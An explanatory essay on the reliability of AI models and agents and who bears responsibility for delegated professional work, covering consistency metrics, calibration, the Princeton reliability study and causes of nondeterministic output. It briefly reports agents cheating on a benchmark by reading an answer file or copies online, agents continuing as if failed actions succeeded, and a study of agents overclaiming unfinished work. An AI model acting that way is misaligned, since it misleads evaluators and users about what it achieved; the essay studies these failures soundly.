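# The Reliability Limits of AI Models and Responsibility for Delegated Work

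## The question and the terms it uses

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to write new text in reply to a request. People now use these models for much of the work that professionals are paid to do, such as drafting contracts, writing software, summarising medical notes and preparing accounts. The models are hard to rely on because the same one can do a task well once and badly the next time, and the bad result often looks just like the good one. This raises the practical question of whether anyone should delegate work to a model, and the moral and legal question of who is responsible when the work is wrong.

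In an invented but ordinary case, an accountant for a small furniture maker gives a model the March ledger on Monday and asks for a one-page summary of the month's income and costs. The summary is correct. On Thursday she mislays the page and gives the same model the same ledger and request. The new summary is just as fluent, but its March income includes a £6,000 deposit for a kitchen that the firm won't deliver until May. The deposit isn't income until the firm delivers the kitchen, so the summary overstates March profit by £6,000. Nothing in the wording reveals the mistake, and if she had asked only on Thursday, she would have had no earlier summary to compare with this one.

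A *run* is one attempt by a model at one task, so her two attempts are two runs. *Accuracy* is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over tasks; one good run and one bad run on a single ledger give an accuracy of 50%. In both runs the model only wrote text. If she had connected it to her bookkeeping software and let it open the ledger, post corrections and email the client, it would have been an *agent*, a language model that acts through tools over many steps. An agent's mistake can take effect before anyone has read its output.

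*Delegation* means handing over a task so that the result takes effect without a person redoing or fully checking it. The accountant delegates if she forwards Thursday's page to the furniture maker's bank unread. She also delegates if she only skims it for typing errors first, because that would not have found the deposit. In *assistive use*, a competent person judges the output on its merits before it has any effect. The accountant would check the page against the ledger and ask whether each item belongs in March before sending it. The two can look identical to an observer, who may see the same person use the same software and send the same email to the bank.

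Now suppose the bank lends money because of the wrong page. A person has *responsibility* for an outcome when others can fairly praise or blame her for it. *Accountability* is the duty of whoever holds a certain role to explain the outcome and bear its consequences. *Liability* is the legal duty to pay compensation or take a penalty. The same person often has all three, but she can have one without the others. The accountant owes her client an explanation because she is his accountant, even if nobody could fairly blame her for missing an error that was so well hidden. She may also have to pay for the loss, depending on her contract and on the law, which courts have begun to apply to work done with AI.

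### Why high scores leave the question open

Models have improved a great deal, so one might expect the problem to fade. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model of that name had scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The figure is the company's own, and the same announcement invited users to "delegate tasks with greater confidence". Stronger models have come out since. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on 17 November, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

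Businesses are using these models more and more. According to OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, the average active business user sent 3.5 times as many weekly requests to the company's large reasoning models in late November 2026 as in late April, while requests to all its models grew 1.4 times.

A test score is an average over many pieces of work, but a professional signs each piece individually. Suppose a model summarizes 95% of ledgers correctly and the accountant uses it to prepare monthly summaries for forty clients. She should expect about two wrong summaries a month, but she can't tell from the score which two will be wrong. Each of those clients receives a wrong summary that she has signed.

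How much this matters depends on whether she can predict which summaries will be bad. If the two bad ones always came from clients who take deposits, she could do those ledgers herself and delegate the rest. If they could come from any of the forty, she couldn't do that. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the way developers test agents, because accuracy alone can't distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate, and it counts a harmless formatting slip the same as deleting a file. The paper uses *reliability* to mean how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs, and how limited the harm is when it fails.

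A recent result on work close to the accountant's shows how much a model's average performance can differ from what it does dependably. AA-AnalystAgent is a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in which models answer questions about real spreadsheets and reports. In one task, the model must use a state health programme's expenditure reports to work out how much the programme spent on medical transport. According to OpenAI's figure, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five independent attempts.

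A model that is right every time on 62.5% of questions can have a wide range of average accuracies. If it failed every attempt at the remaining 37.5%, its accuracy would be 62.5%. If it got each of those questions right four times out of five, its accuracy would be 92.5%. So "92.5% accurate" and "right every time on five questions in eight" could describe the same model.

*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) presents a deliberately hard benchmark of work in finance, law, chip design, biology and other fields. In early November, the best model scored 12%. Models can get near-perfect results on some hard tests and very poor ones on others, so the mathematics score shouldn't be used to predict how well a model will do accounting.

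### What users say

Users raise the worry themselves. For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account on Claude.ai, its consumer service, to an interview about what they wanted from AI and what they feared about it. A version of Claude conducted the interviews, and classifiers built on Claude sorted the answers. In all, 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages.

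Anthropic published the results in March 2026 as *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Unreliability was the most common concern, raised by 26.7% of respondents, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). This category included hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), inaccuracy, fake citations, and checking so burdensome that it defeats the purpose of using AI. One respondent in the United States called this burden a permanent "fact-check tax". Governance, a category that includes the lack of clear liability when AI causes harm, concerned 14.7% of respondents.

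Unreliability was the most common concern, but that doesn't mean it was the most feared. Respondents raised 2.3 distinct concerns on average, and many who mentioned unreliability also mentioned something that bothered them more. Worry about jobs and the economy predicted how people felt about AI overall better than worry about unreliability did.

The survey also recruited only volunteers who already used Claude, so it presumably missed some people who had stopped using it because of its mistakes. Anthropic offers the interviewer on its Free, Pro and Max plans but not on Claude for Work, its product for organisations. The Decoder's *Claude survey*, an article on a later analysis of the same interviews, calls the sample far from representative and notes that it includes no enterprise users. An accountant who used Claude only through her firm's licence, for example, would not have been invited.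 The survey is therefore good evidence that the concern is widespread among people who choose to use these systems, but it is weak evidence about employees whose firms chose for them.

Anthropic looked at each interview as a whole and found that 37% of respondents said unreliability gets in the way of good decisions. Of those, 79% had experienced this first-hand. Nearly half of the lawyers had experienced it, yet lawyers also reported the highest rates of actual benefit to their decisions, so unreliability hasn't simply driven professionals away.

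### The argument in four steps

Many people draw a stronger conclusion from all this, which is that nobody should hand professional work over to AI. Laid out in full, the argument runs:

1. Models behave inconsistently. The same task, run again under the same conditions, can come out right one time and wrong the next.
2. So nobody can tell in advance which outputs are sound.
3. So unchecked delegation is unjustified, and no professional can properly vouch for the result.
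4. So AI should only assist.

"In advance" in the second step has to mean before the output takes effect. Plenty of people can tell afterwards, the bank included.

Each "so" in the argument depends on an assumption that the line before it doesn't contain, and even the starting observation is a matter of degree. The argument is still attractive because it starts from something anyone can observe and ends in a simple rule.

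Models are inconsistent to very different degrees. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested models on 161 tasks on reading scientific images, running each task three times. The models solved similar numbers of tasks when one success in three was enough, but the top scorers repeated their successes more often. The leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, was right all three times on 103 tasks and failed at least once on the other 58.

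If consistency can differ that much between models, it can presumably improve, but how fast is disputed. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. In *New Paper*, a plain-language companion piece, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that a straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect progress to follow that line, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. It also matters what a model is compared with. Human accountants have bad days too, and the first step doesn't establish whether they have them less often than models do.

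Inconsistency alone doesn't mean that nobody can tell which of a model's answers are wrong. A bookkeeper who makes mistakes at random but puts a question mark beside every entry she is unsure of is inconsistent, but still quite easy to work with. So it matters a great deal whether models can flag the answers they are unsure of. The early evidence isn't encouraging. On one of the two benchmarks that Rabanser and colleagues used, most models did no better than chance at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones.

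Better models also don't necessarily make errors easier to spot. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test in which models work through long projects built from emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts. The best model at the time, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on 3% of the tasks. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable results, which anyone would notice. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that only emerge from reading several sources together. Still, some errors can be found from the output alone. The accountant can see in a minute whether a column adds up, though checking whether the deposit belongs in it may take longer.

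The third step contains two claims, and a critic could accept either one without the other. The claim that unchecked delegation is unjustified depends on how much harm an error does and how often errors occur. If a model were right 99% of the time, its users could perhaps accept the remaining 1% of errors, even if they were unpredictable. Rabanser and colleagues list this among the reasons they could be wrong. They answer that autonomous, high-stakes work needs reliability somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%, or one failure in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand, and that they don't think models of this kind are on track to reach it. This answer applies only to high-stakes work, which may not include a one-page summary for the client's own use.

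The claim about vouching depends on what "vouch" means. An accountant who hasn't checked a page can't honestly vouch for it if that means saying "I know this is right", but she can if it means saying "I will take responsibility if this is wrong", much as an insurer covers events it can't foresee. Partners in professional firms have long signed junior staff's work without redoing it line by line. Whether a model can take the junior's place in this arrangement is an open question.

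"AI should only assist" is one of several conclusions that could follow. A firm might instead delegate only those tasks where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, or have software test each result before anyone uses it. The rule also depends on the person doing the checking. Rabanser and colleagues allow a reliability "discount" for tools that support a human, because somebody reviews the output, but the discount is justified only to the extent that the review catches errors. A tired accountant with forty summaries to approve may let the deposit through, and one who checks every ledger line by line may save no time.

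## Reliability as something other than accuracy

Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear reactors have long measured more than how often a machine works. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires flight-critical software to run the same way every time and aims for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets response times for the digital computers in reactors and has modelled thousands of ways a reactor could fail. In a paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University drew on what these practices have in common to define four dimensions of reliability for AI agents: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

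*Consistency* is getting the same outcome when the same task runs again under the same conditions, which the accountant did not get between Monday and Thursday. *Robustness* is performing just as well when the wording, data format or tools change but the task doesn't, for example if she asks for "March on a page" instead of a "one-page summary". *Predictability* is whether the model's stated confidence is lower on the runs it gets wrong. *Safety* here means only how often an agent breaks the rules it works under and how much harm follows when it does. A £6,000 error that reaches the bank could do far more harm than a typing error in the summary.

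Software engineers define reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues don't use this definition because they think nobody can yet fill in its terms for an agent. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it isn't clear what counts as a failure. People also ask agents to do almost anything, so there is no fixed mix of tasks from which to calculate a failure rate, and the websites and software around an agent keep changing. Rabanser and colleagues instead offer their four dimensions as a working set of measurements. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), by other researchers, keeps all four and adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory.

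### Two agents with the same accuracy

To measure outcome consistency, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and take p, the share of runs that succeed. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p). This is 0 when all the runs agree and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when exactly half succeed. Dividing by 0.25 and subtracting from 1 gives the consistency of one task:

1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = (2p − 1)²

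The agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five agree, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

Two hypothetical agents each attempt the same 100 tasks. Agent A always solves the same 90 tasks and never solves the other 10. Agent B solves every task with probability 0.9. Both are 90% accurate. For Agent A, p is either 1 or 0 on each task, and both values give a score of 1. For Agent B, p is 0.9 on every task, which gives a score of (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64.

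Two other measures show the difference between the agents more clearly. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |
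| pass@5 | 90% | 99.999% |
| pass^5 | 90% | 59% |

Agent A is easier to work around, for the same reason that the accountant would prefer her wrong summaries to always come from the same clients. But if someone runs B five times on a task and keeps the majority answer, that answer will be right about 99% of the time, whereas running A again changes nothing. Inconsistency is therefore sometimes easier to fix than consistent failure, at least for work like a summary, which has no effect until somebody uses it. Repeating a task like issuing a refund is riskier, because each run could pay the customer again.

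Testers don't know p, so they estimate these measures from n runs, of which c succeeded. For pass^k, they count the ways to pick k runs from the c successes and divide by the ways to pick k runs from all n. *WRIT* (2026), a paper on training customer-facing agents, uses this formula and credits the measure to Yao and colleagues, who created the customer-service benchmark τ-bench in 2024. For pass@k, testers count the ways to pick k runs from the failures, divide by the same total, and subtract the result from 1. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives this formula. An agent with six successes in eight runs has a pass^2 of 15/28, or 54%, and a pass@2 of 27/28, or 96%.

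An agent that failed every task on every run would get a perfect consistency score of 1. Real agents come close to this on some kinds of work. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash made three attempts at each of 18 tasks in one category, and none got every decision right. Its pass@3 and pass^3 were both zero, so by this measure it was completely consistent.

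Testing an agent on five runs also slightly inflates its score. Agent B will succeed by luck on all five runs for 59% of its tasks, and each of those tasks scores 1. Its expected score is therefore 0.71, although the score calculated from its true success rate is 0.64.

Rabanser and colleagues got the consistency measure wrong at first, and four readers independently told them so. The formula in their preprint used a variance estimate that is too high for pass-or-fail data by a factor of K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs. Any task on which the runs disagreed got a negative score, which the formula raised to 0, so four successes in five counted the same as an even split. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the group's public results page, explains the error and uses the corrected formula. The 30% to 75% range for outcome consistency in the group's companion post predates the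 correction and no longer holds. In the tracker's current table, which also includes newer models, the range is 0.55 to 0.87.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model's stated confidence can be informative in two ways, *calibration* and *discrimination*, and it can have either without the other. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates the runs that succeed from those that fail.

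To measure calibration, Rabanser and colleagues sort runs into groups by stated confidence. In each group they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of runs that succeeded, and then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = sum over groups of (runs in group ÷ all runs) × |share that succeeded − average confidence|

The score is 1 minus the error, so higher is better. Discrimination is the share of all possible pairs of one successful run and one failed run in which the successful run had the higher confidence. A score of 1 means the confidence levels separate successes from failures perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

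Suppose two models each prepare the accountant's forty monthly summaries, and each gets 38 right and 2 wrong. Model C assigns 95% confidence to every summary. Since 38 out of 40 is 95%, its calibration error is zero, but she can't tell which two to check. Its discrimination is 0.5, if ties count as half. Model D assigns 70% confidence to each correct summary and 50% to each wrong one. Its calibration is poor, with an error of 0.31, mostly because its confidence in the correct summaries is far too low. But its discrimination is perfect, and once she has noticed the pattern, she only has to check the two summaries marked 50%.

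Rabanser and colleagues also use the Brier score, which combines the two properties. They calculate it as 1 minus the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Model C scores 0.95 and Model D scores 0.90, so the model that is less useful to her scores higher. This matters because the Brier score is the only predictability measure in the group's overall reliability score.

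### What the Princeton study found

The study covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps, and the study used 165 of them. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the agent talks to a customer and changes bookings or issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26.

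The researchers ran every task five times, then tested it again with five rewordings of the instructions, some with typos and abbreviations. They made tools fail at random, changed the format of dates and field names, and asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. The language model GPT-4o judged whether the agents had broken any rules and how serious the violations were.

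The group also had to stop the agents from cheating. Some had been able to open a file that contained GAIA's answers, and others had gone to websites that host copies of the benchmark. Princeton blocked access to both before the final results.

Outcome consistency was modest throughout, and agents often solved a task on some runs and failed it on others. They tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and the cost of a run varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones or more so, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to approach a task.

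Agents did better on robustness, which the group scores as accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. Most agents scored close to 1 when tools failed or data formats changed, but some became much less accurate when the instructions were simply reworded. Most of the leading models handled rewording well on τ-bench, but several dropped sharply on GAIA, perhaps because a small misreading can lead an agent to run an entirely different web search.

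The good scores for handling tool failures may reflect the test more than the agents. Faults occurred in 20% of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode the testing software then retries the call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. On those figures, all three retries fail about one time in ten, so the agent would receive a fault from only about 2% of calls.

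A different test of robustness gave almost the opposite pattern. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) tested two older agents on programming, data and tool-use tasks. Their pass-or-fail results stayed fairly stable when the tasks were reworded, with consistency scores of 0.75 to 0.90, but became less stable when the working environment changed. When tools had to use XML instead of JSON (both common data formats), the agent running on the model Kimi-K2 kept producing XML with missing brackets and mismatched tags, and its accuracy fell to 0.1%. How well an agent handles one kind of change is therefore a poor guide to how well it will handle another.

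On predictability, calibration has clearly improved in recent models, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, but from such a low base that most models' confidence still didn't distinguish successful runs from failed ones. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed a modest ability to do this. On GAIA, most models had some of this ability, but it hasn't noticeably improved, and in some of the latest models it got worse. A user can increasingly trust a model's estimate of how often it will be right, but still can't depend on it to identify the cases it gets wrong.

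All of this depends on the agents' own ratings of their confidence. An anonymous reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a site for reviews of unpublished papers, objects that phrasing can sway such ratings and that they may not reveal when an agent is confidently wrong. Rabanser and colleagues reply in effect that most users have no alternative, because companies don't give them access to the internal signals that researchers could use to estimate confidence in other ways.

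The most recent models broke fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. The group leaves safety out of the overall reliability score because an average would hide the harm from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and is catastrophic the other 1%.

### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues' main finding, that reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months, is hard to test because the two are measured on different scales. Accuracy is a share of runs. The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, and even weak agents do well on some of these. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether a rise of 0.1 in reliability is a small improvement or a large one.

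In the tracker's own table, reliability still lags accuracy, but the lag looks much smaller when both are measured by how far they fall short of a perfect score. The least accurate agent succeeds on 16.7% of runs and has a reliability of 0.69, while the most accurate succeeds on 80.0% and has a reliability of 0.85. These are differences of 63 percentage points in accuracy and 0.16 in reliability. Measured by shortfall, the more accurate agent has about three-quarters fewer failures and is about half as far from perfect reliability.

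More accurate agents tend to be more reliable. The six most reliable agents in the table are also the six most accurate, and across all 15 the correlation between the two scores is about 0.92, out of a maximum of 1.

Some of this correlation comes from how the measures are defined. An agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so it becomes more "predictable" by succeeding more often. Three of the four most reliable agents in the table have accuracies of 79.0%, 80.0% and 79.1% and Brier scores of 0.80, 0.81 and 0.80, almost the same scores they would have gotten by always claiming 100% confidence. Predictability also varies far more between agents than consistency or robustness does, so it accounts for much of the spread in the overall score.

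Consistency alone follows accuracy much less closely. An agent with 27.6% accuracy scores 0.76 for overall consistency, and one with 80.0% accuracy scores 0.77. This fits the headline better, although the weaker agent presumably gets part of its score from failing the same tasks every time.

The PREreview reviewer raises similar doubts about the overall score. Equal weights make little sense for a bank, which should care far more about serious violations than about variable running costs. If the dimensions overlap, the average also counts the same property twice. Rabanser and colleagues accept that the weights are a choice and tell users to look at the individual measures, where their case is stronger. Discrimination on GAIA has stagnated, and Princeton found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on that benchmark but no more reliable.

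A more basic objection is that developers might as well concentrate on capability, because an agent that is right every time is also perfectly consistent and can justifiably report full confidence. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds at 100% accuracy, but answer that agents are far from that level on realistic work and will probably remain so, because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. Below that level, two agents with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter to users, as Agents A and B do.

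The study's consistency formula shows that the objection holds only when an agent is close to perfect. For a given accuracy, consistency is lowest when every task has the same chance of success, so Agent B is as inconsistent as a 90% accurate agent can be. The lowest possible score is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%, where an agent can hardly be inconsistent at all. The objection is therefore a reasonable forecast for narrow tasks that models have almost mastered, but it poorly describes most of the agents in the study, none of which averaged more than 80% accuracy.

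### Results for newer models

The newest models in the study are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Princeton had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, and the tracker has no results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or their successors. Other groups have since run some of these models repeatedly on the same tasks, but they report pass^k rather than the full set of Princeton measures.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft and several universities, tested agents 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. A run counted as a success only if it left the company's records exactly right. Claude Opus 5 had the highest accuracy, 66.50%, and succeeded on all 20 runs for 47.53% of tasks. If its chance of success had been 66.50% on every task, it would have succeeded on all 20 runs for about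 three tasks in 10,000. It is therefore much more like Agent A than Agent B, because there is a large set of tasks that it gets right every time.

Kimi-K3's accuracy was only nine points lower, at 57.37%, but it succeeded on all 20 runs for just 17.60% of tasks. A company that chose between the two models on accuracy alone would miss most of the difference. Qwen3.8-27B was even less consistent, solving 89.35% of tasks at least once but only 10.93% every time. It is about a hundredth the size of Kimi-K3, so small models aren't always more consistent.

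In the same experiment, Li and colleagues attributed about 80% of failed runs, averaged across models, to agents that couldn't recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful search, and sometimes carried on as if the action had worked. This category is broader than the faults in the Princeton study, and the figure is a share of failures, not a failure rate, so the two findings don't flatly contradict each other. But agents clearly still don't reliably recover from ordinary setbacks.

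The evidence closest to the accountant's work comes from auditing. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on completing 45 audit workpapers for invented companies. Workpapers are the spreadsheets in which auditors record their checks and conclusions. Each model attempted each workpaper eight times. Several of the researchers work for Modus, an audit company, and licensed auditors prepared or reviewed the reference answers.

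Every model met more than 85% of the individual grading criteria on average, but an attempt passed only if it met all of them. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 69.17% of attempts. It passed all eight attempts on 20 of the 45 workpapers (44.44%). Claude Fable 5.1 was slightly less accurate, at 65.83%, but passed all eight attempts on only 14.

These figures also show that Claude Opus 5.5 passed 89 of 200 attempts on the other 25 workpapers. It may have failed some of these workpapers every time, but on average a firm that handed it one would have had about a 45% chance of getting back work that passed. Even its work on the 20 workpapers it always passed may contain mistakes, because the graders checked an average of ten items in each workpaper, not every cell.

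## Why the same request can get different answers

A model may pass an audit workpaper on one attempt and fail it on the next for several reasons. Models choose words partly at random, and the servers that run them don't always do the arithmetic in the same order. The user may have worded the request differently, or the company may have changed the model or the service without telling her. Each cause needs its own remedy, and removing all the randomness wouldn't necessarily make the model more accurate.

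### Random choice of words

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software then picks one at random, weighted by these probabilities. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the software for Claude usually picks from only the most likely tokens, which together account for 99% or 99.9% of the total probability.

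A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the software favours the most likely token. At temperature 1, it uses the model's probabilities as they are. At any other temperature T above 0, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the accountant's model reaches the £6,000 deposit and gives a probability of 0.9 to "deferred" and 0.1 to "income". At temperature 1, the summary goes wrong one time in ten. At 0.5, the probabilities become 0.81 and 0.01 before rescaling, so it goes wrong about one time in eighty. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token, so this mistake should never happen.

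A single word can matter this much because the model calculates each token from all the text before it. Once "income" is in the text, the model will probably add £6,000 to the March total as well.

Users can't always solve this problem by setting the temperature to 0, because some models don't allow it. OpenAI fixed the temperature of its model o1 at 1, for example. Temperature 0 also helps only when the most likely token is the right one. If the two probabilities were reversed, it would put the error in every summary. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared temperatures across 90 combinations of model, text length and hardware. In 40% of them, accuracy was highest at a temperature above 0, although choosing a better model generally made more difference than adjusting the temperature.

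### Arithmetic that depends on other users

Even at temperature 0, most commercial services don't return the same text every time. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025).

The explanation starts with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so one that kept three would store 1,230 + 23.4 as 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Because of this rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because adding 0.1 to such a large number doesn't change the digits the computer keeps. But 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. When Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals.

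A model performs a vast number of additions for every token. Engineers often blamed the chips for changing the order, because a chip has many processing cores that work at the same time and may finish in a different order on each run. Thinking Machines Lab found that this wasn't the cause. It repeated one large matrix multiplication, a basic operation in language models, 1,000 times on the same chip and got exactly the same result each time. The order depends instead on how many requests the server processes together:

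1. The server groups requests from different users into a batch and processes them at the same time.
2. If the batch is large, there is enough work for each core to calculate whole sums by itself.
3. If the batch is small, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and then add up their partial totals.
4. Splitting a sum changes the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding, so the model's probabilities for the next token come out slightly different.
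5. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

Most of these differences are too small to matter. But if two tokens are almost equally likely, rounding can decide which one gets the higher probability, and at temperature 0 the software always picks that one. The accountant's two summaries could differ solely because the service was busier on Thursday than on Monday.

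Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, and 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" while 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so this difference was harmless.

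The company then rewrote the operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The fix slows generation. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds without it, 55 seconds with the first version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports that a later version, for the model-serving software SGLang, cut the average slowdown to about 34%. This version can also repeat the random choices, so that output is reproducible even above temperature 0. LMSYS still recommends this mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results, because it is significantly slower.

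Repeated runs can also differ in their conclusions. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge which of two answers was better for 50 prompts, ten times each at temperature 0. The model gave the same verdict all ten times for 40 prompts. For the other ten, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time. The overall winner never changed, so someone who looked only at the totals would have missed these disagreements.

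Newer models can give more consistent answers. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 classified 774 reports by agents that had left their work unfinished. Over eight runs on identical input, it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreement was over the fine distinction between claiming to have finished and merely failing to mention the unfinished work.

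### Changes in wording

Making a model's arithmetic repeatable would help less than one might expect, because people rarely send exactly the same request twice. An accountant's request may sound businesslike one month and worried the next.

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested changes like these on medical cases. They excluded cases in which the patient's gender could matter medically, then swapped or removed it in the rest. They also rewrote some descriptions in a more colourful or more anxious tone. Ten doctors and five older models then decided whether the patient could manage at home, should see someone in person, or needed a test or referral. On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the doctors' majority view 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual doctors did (90.5%). When the tone was more colourful, its score fell by ten percentage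 points.

Because the rewriting might have accidentally changed the medical facts, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases in which the doctors' majority view stayed the same. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average, and two smaller models lost 13 and 14. The doctors' scores barely moved, but selecting cases with a stable majority partly guarantees that. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the drops, because the researchers had asked each model three times and taken the majority answer.

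Some 2026 models are much less sensitive to changes in presentation, at least on a simpler test. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) had models choose the better of two answers, then repeated the test with the order swapped. GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on about 11% of pairs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 2% to 4%.

### Changes to the model or the service

The same request can get a different answer because the company running the model has changed something since the user last sent it. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic mistakenly began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts, which made the answers worse. A routine change on 29 August made the error more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got several bad answers in a row while others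 noticed nothing.

Two more faults overlapped with this one. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other made the software drop the most likely token, but only at certain batch sizes, so a request could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. A user would have had little chance of working out what was wrong.

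Complaints returned in spring 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quoted a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, who had written that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". A week later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code, its programming tool, and related products:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. It showed users a notice about this.
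- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning from any session that had been idle for more than an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. A broader set of tests later showed that this instruction lowered scores on one evaluation by 3%.

The models themselves had not changed, and developers who connected to them directly saw no difference. The accountant therefore cannot tell from the model alone whether she is using the same system as last month.

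A company can also put a different model behind the same name. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek reassigned existing model names to its V4-Flash model on 24 April 2026, so a program that kept requesting an old name would have received answers from a different model. DeepSeek recorded the change in its public change log, and OpenAI also disclosed its 29 October update to GPT-6 Luna, the model in free ChatGPT. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), OpenAI's safety document shows that the new version makes more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of the company's measures. Its score on HealthBench, a set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. The new version still made fewer factual errors than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. But people who didn't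 read the release notes or the safety document wouldn't have known that the answers had become less accurate since 7 October.

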